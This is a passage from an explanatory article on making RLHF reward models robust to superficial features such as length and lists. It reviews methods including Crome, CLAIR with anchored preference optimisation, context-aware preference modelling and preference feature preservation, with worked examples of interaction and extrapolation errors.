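The paper supports the method with a theorem for an idealised case, in which the error depends mainly on the number of causal attributes and hardly at all on the number of spurious ones. The theorem allows pairs of causal attributes to interact, but it assumes that changing a causal attribute doesn't alter any spurious ones. The paper acknowledges that such changes do happen. For example, making an answer clearer often makes it longer.

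### How well Crome works

These are the RewardBench results for Bradley–Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs to weaken superficial cues:

| Training method | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
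| Crome | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

Crome's advantage over RRM came mostly from safety, and it did worse on Chat-Hard, where the difference between good and bad answers is subtle. Its advantage was larger, at 5.3 points on average, for models that read both answers together instead of scoring each separately. On reWordBench, Crome models of this type beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Crome's accuracy was still about 20% lower there than on RewardBench, compared with about 22% lower for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to superficial changes remained.

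Srivastava and colleagues then had a language model write several answers to each of 2,985 prompts. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and GPT-4 compared the selections. With 4 answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's selection in 28% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 14%. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome's lead grew because there were fewer ties. It won about 67% of the decided comparisons in both cases, so the results don't show that it becomes more reliable when there are more answers to choose from.

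Part of the improvement may come from the knowledge of the language model that rewrites the answers. The gains shrank but persisted when a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, replaced Gemini. Gemma-3-27B is still much larger than the reward model, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

Crome also relies on a language model's judgment of which features should matter. This is reasonable for accuracy, but for features such as warmth, it could train a reward model to ignore something people want.

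*DynaCF* (2026) makes its edits with simple rules instead of a language model, and requires edits to mathematics and code to preserve elements such as numbers. This gives developers more control over off-target changes but limits the features they can vary. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate relevant from irrelevant information inside the reward model. On mathematical problems, its scores varied less with answer length than those of two methods that had length specified as the feature to ignore. Lower sensitivity to length is an advantage only where length shouldn't affect the score.

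### Contrastive revisions

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues earlier used similar pairs to train a language model directly, without a reward model. They start with an answer from the model they want to train, then have a stronger model improve it with as few changes as possible. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one. They call the method CLAIR, for contrastive learning from AI revisions.

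One of their examples is an answer about a table of restaurants. The original says that two of the five are in Paris, and GPT-4-turbo's revision corrects this to three but also adds a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". GPT-4-turbo was told to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together, so the pairs don't isolate a single feature, although the two responses in each pair are more alike than those in ordinary pairs.

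The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of pairs, all built from the same 32,000 prompts. They measured the results on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the largest gain from any training objective, in percentage points, and the average overlap in wording between the two responses:

| How the pairs were made | Overlap | Gain, June 2024 version | Gain, August 2024 version |
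|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model revises the model's answer (CLAIR) | 43% | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| Judge picks between two of the model's own answers | 39% | 4.65 | 5.35 |
| Judge picks between other models' answers | 18% | 2.70 | 4.80 |
| Stronger model writes a new answer, which always wins | 24% | 2.45 | 5.05 |

The first and last rows are the most informative comparison, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the winning answers in both. Under the most common training objective, the revisions improved the June score by 0.55 points, while the new answers lowered it by 5.00. Good winning answers were therefore not enough, because the losing answers also had to be similar enough to them for the difference to be useful.

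The gains in the table are somewhat overstated because they come from the best of 18 saved versions of each model, chosen by their scores on the same test. CLAIR also had the highest average gain across those versions. On AlpacaEval, where an automated judge compares whole answers, training on the judge's picks between the model's own answers produced a gain of 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for training on the revisions.

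### Why the winning response may still be a bad example

Suppose the chosen response in a pair deserves 8 out of 10 and the rejected one 6, but the model being trained already writes answers that deserve 9. Training the model to produce the chosen response more often could make its answers worse.

The common objective, direct preference optimisation or DPO, doesn't prevent this. It defines a response's reward as

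$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model now gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. DPO then applies the Bradley–Terry penalty to the difference between the two rewards. It can widen the difference by making the chosen response likelier, by making both likelier, or by making both less likely.

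Anchored preference optimisation (APO) specifies which way the probabilities should move. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested two versions. With $r_w$ as the reward of the chosen response and $r_l$ that of the rejected one, their penalties are

$$\text{APO-zero} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

$$\text{APO-down} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, which suits pairs whose chosen response is better than the model's usual output. APO-down makes both less likely, especially the rejected one, which suits pairs whose chosen response is worse than the model's usual output. The results fit this reasoning. On the pairs made with revisions, APO-zero worked best and APO-down lowered the model's score. On the pairs made from other models' answers, where about 80% of the chosen responses came from weaker models, APO-down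 worked best.

More recent work tries to identify the important differences without editing the pair. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to list how two responses differ, label each difference material or immaterial, turn the material ones into criteria, and then choose a response. In the last stage of training, the model gets credit only if it picks the right response and its reasons match a list of verified differences.

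The 8-billion-parameter version scores 76.1% on RM-Bench, the test that sets style against correctness. That is the best result in the paper's comparison but well below Skywork-Reward-V2's 92.8%. The paper's instructions also treat formatting as immaterial unless the prompt asks for it, so a list in a letter of condolence would count as immaterial even though many readers would object to it.

### How an interaction becomes a training error

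Suppose a list adds 1 point to a set of instructions and subtracts 1 point from a letter of condolence. A developer has controlled pairs that differ only in whether they use a list, and 80% are instructions. The version with a list wins 73.1% of the first kind and 26.9% of the second, so overall it wins

$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.269 = 0.639$$

A Bradley–Terry model with a single weight for lists sees only this overall rate. The weight that fits it best is

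$$\ln\frac{0.639}{0.361} \approx 0.57$$

The model therefore adds 0.57 points for a list in a condolence letter, where the true value is −1. More judgements from the same mix would only make the estimate of 0.57 more precise. Each pair was perfectly controlled, so better editing wouldn't help either.

The developer might notice the lists in condolence letters and add training pairs in which the version with a list always loses. Starting from 1,000 original pairs, this has the following effect:

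| Pairs added | Overall win rate for lists | Learned weight | Error in instructions | Error in condolences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.9% | +0.57 | −0.43 | +1.57 |
| 277 | 50.0% | 0 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 500 | 42.6% | −0.30 | −1.30 | +0.70 |
| 1,375 | 26.9% | −1.00 | −2.00 | 0 |

In every row of the table, the sizes of the two errors add up to 2 points. Adding pairs reduces the error for condolences and increases the error for instructions by the same amount, and the weight in the last row is right for one prompt in five. It makes no difference whether the new pairs are all condolence letters, because a model with one weight for lists can't use that information.

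Adding an interaction term, like the one in a factorial test, solves this by letting the weight depend on the context. A weight of +1 for lists, with −2 added for condolences, fits both win rates exactly.

Modern reward models take the prompt as input, so they can learn such a rule without anyone writing it down. They are still likely to fail if condolence letters with lists are rare in the training data, or if the prompt doesn't give the context. For example, "Write to Maria about what happens next" might concern a new job or a funeral.

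*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls information that affects raters' choices but isn't available to the model hidden context. It proves that, when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate against the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This rule takes little account of how strongly a minority feels. If a list subtracted 10 points from a condolence letter instead of 1, its average value would be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. It would still win 58.5% of comparisons, so the learned weight would be positive, at 0.34.

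One proposed remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something hidden may affect the preferences. The developer can use the range to spot a possible problem with lists, but not to work out which letters should have them.

### Training on preferences that reverse

Another approach is to state the context and train on pairs whose preferred response depends on it. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces more than 20,000 examples in which the same prompt and two responses appear with different contexts that reverse the preference. In one example, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context calls for verified facts about nutrition and history, and the other for the economic effects on the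 food industry.

Each response in such examples is preferred once, so a model that ignores the context can't do better than guessing, even if it has a fixed preference for lists or any other feature of the responses. Pitis and colleagues found that existing models benefited from the added context but sometimes didn't fully account for it. After training on reversals, a 7-billion-parameter reward model used context better than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B on the datasets they tested.

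GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, which the researchers designed to be clear, so the right answer is fairly easy to see given the context. Users' messages are seldom so explicit. The paper shows that the total error is at most the error in judging responses within a context plus the error from misjudging the context. Training on reversals addresses only the error in judging responses.

### Asking about one feature at a time

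People can also provide more information than an overall choice. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) presents a method for robots rather than text. A robot arm might need to keep away from a hot stove but can safely pass over a cold one. *Context Matters* argues that the person's preference for safety is the same in both cases, and that heat changes only how much distance from the stove matters.

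The method first learns a "calibrated feature". A person sees two situations and says in which the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove, or says there is no difference. If both stoves are off, the right response is "no difference", wherever the robot's arm is. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these judgements turns the raw distance into a value that depends on the situation. The method then uses ordinary preference judgements to set the weight of each calibrated feature.

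The tests used simulated people in three settings, where the robot carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Rival methods were initially trained on the same number of judgements, but those judgements were about overall preference. With only 5 to 10 further preference judgements, calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features in a setting instead of one.

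Twelve people then taught the robot their own preferences for two features, with 100 judgements for each. They rated the calibrated features as closer to what they wanted than the raw ones, even after only 25 judgements, and saw little improvement between 50 and 100. Six people broadly agreed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and the other six described five different variations.

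For text, a rater might see a recipe and a condolence letter, both with lists, and judge which one's format better suits its purpose. Ordinary preference judgements never compare answers to different prompts. "Suitable format" could then have a weight of +1 everywhere, since it would mean a list in the recipe and prose in the letter. This replaces the original feature, as Oddie replaces happiness with desert, and it works only if raters can judge the new feature consistently. The study did not test whether they can do so with text.

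### Asking which features mattered

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people to compare two options overall and feature by feature, and to describe which features mattered. The method treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It then swaps the irrelevant features between the two options and keeps the original preference, which creates new training pairs without further human effort.

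Suppose someone chooses between two mushrooms that differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell, and gives only colour as the reason. We can swap any combination of the other five features between the two mushrooms, so one judgement yields up to 2<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 31 additional pairs. Colour is the only feature that matches the preference in every pair, so a model trained on these pairs can learn that colour determined the choice.

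In simulations with mushrooms, this method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference judgements required, especially when few features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from people's written descriptions. The flights themselves were lists of values such as price and number of stops, so this task didn't test the method on ordinary prose.

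A study with 36 people, 12 per question type, gave similar results for mushrooms. Describing the important features didn't significantly increase the time people took or their frustration, though a moderate increase could easily go undetected in groups of 12. The participants knew exactly which features mattered because the researchers had given them scoring rules to apply, whereas people judging AI responses often don't know this.

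Peng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping irrelevant features may be difficult in text. A program can exchange two mushrooms' weights, but exchanging the tone of two answers requires rewriting both, which risks changing other features. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. If a rater says she chose a recipe "because of the list", the reward will value lists just as much in condolence letters. The method helps identify which feature led to a preference, but it can make that feature's value depend on context only if the developer includes the context in a feature.

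### Keeping a variety of preferences

A small error in a reward can grow when developers train a model repeatedly on its own answers. In each round, the model writes new answers, a scoring method picks the winners, and training makes answers like them more common. If the scoring method gives lists a slight advantage, they can become more frequent with each round.

In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by keeping the mix of preferred features close to the mix in the original human judgements. GPT-4o first infers which features, such as conciseness or format, explain each human choice. A classifier then learns to predict suitable features for a new prompt, and an adjustment makes the overall proportions match those in the human data. The method turns the predicted features into written instructions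 that guide the model's answer.

The researchers tested this on a language model with 7 billion parameters over four rounds of training. The win rate is on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length:

| Method | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.6% | 901 |
| Repeated DPO | 13.1% | 1,709 |
| SPA, another repeated method | 14.2% | 2,412 |
| Preference feature preservation | 15.2% | 1,187 |

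Preserving the proportions seems to account for much of the improvement in win rate but to have done little to keep the answers short. When the researchers assigned features at random, the win rate fell to 11.6%, but answers still averaged only 1,211 characters. The written instructions may therefore have kept them short.

A model can also use lists in the right proportion of its answers but for the wrong prompts. If 80 prompts ask for instructions, which call for lists, and 20 ask for condolence letters, which don't, a model could use lists in all the letters and 60 of the instructions and still have lists in 80% of its answers. The classifier has to recognise which prompts call for lists, and it learns this from GPT-4o's guesses about why people chose as they did.

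### Going beyond the tested range

Even a reward that is right for every tested pair can fail when training pushes a feature further than anyone tested. Suppose raters compare answers of 100 and 200 words and prefer the longer one by 1 point. The table shows an invented set of true scores and two simple rules that a reward model might learn:

| Length in words | True score | Rule: 1 point per 100 words | Rule: 1 point per doubling |
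|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 800 | 0.5 | 7 | 3 |
| 2,000 | −3 | 19 | 4.3 |

Both rules fit the judgements perfectly, but both wrongly predict that a 2,000-word answer would almost always beat a 200-word one. It would win about 2% of the time. Either rule would work for choosing between answers of 100 and 200 words, but a model trained to maximise the rule's score would learn to write answers at lengths the judgements don't cover.

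In Kim and colleagues' experiment, answers under SPA became 2.7 times as long as before preference training. The win rate rose too, so the longer answers weren't necessarily worse, but the judge was an AI model and the researchers didn't ask people whether they wanted answers of that length. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found a clearer failure with their robot arm. Random sampling left some situations poorly covered, and the calibrated features sometimes failed to reflect that distance from the stove was irrelevant when the stove was off.

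Training can also produce combinations of features that nobody tested. If raters liked warmth in short answers and lists in plain ones, a model might combine warmth, lists and great length, although no pair included all three. Developers often reduce this risk by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. But the penalty applies to all changes and doesn't identify the length at which readers lose patience.

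To find that length, the developer can build pairs of 200 and 400 words, then 400 and 800, and continue until raters stop preferring the longer version. She should do this separately for instructions and condolences, because the turning point may differ. After each round of training, she can compare the lengths of the new answers with the range the pairs covered. If typical answers have reached 600 words and the pairs stopped at 400, she needs new human judgements before training further.
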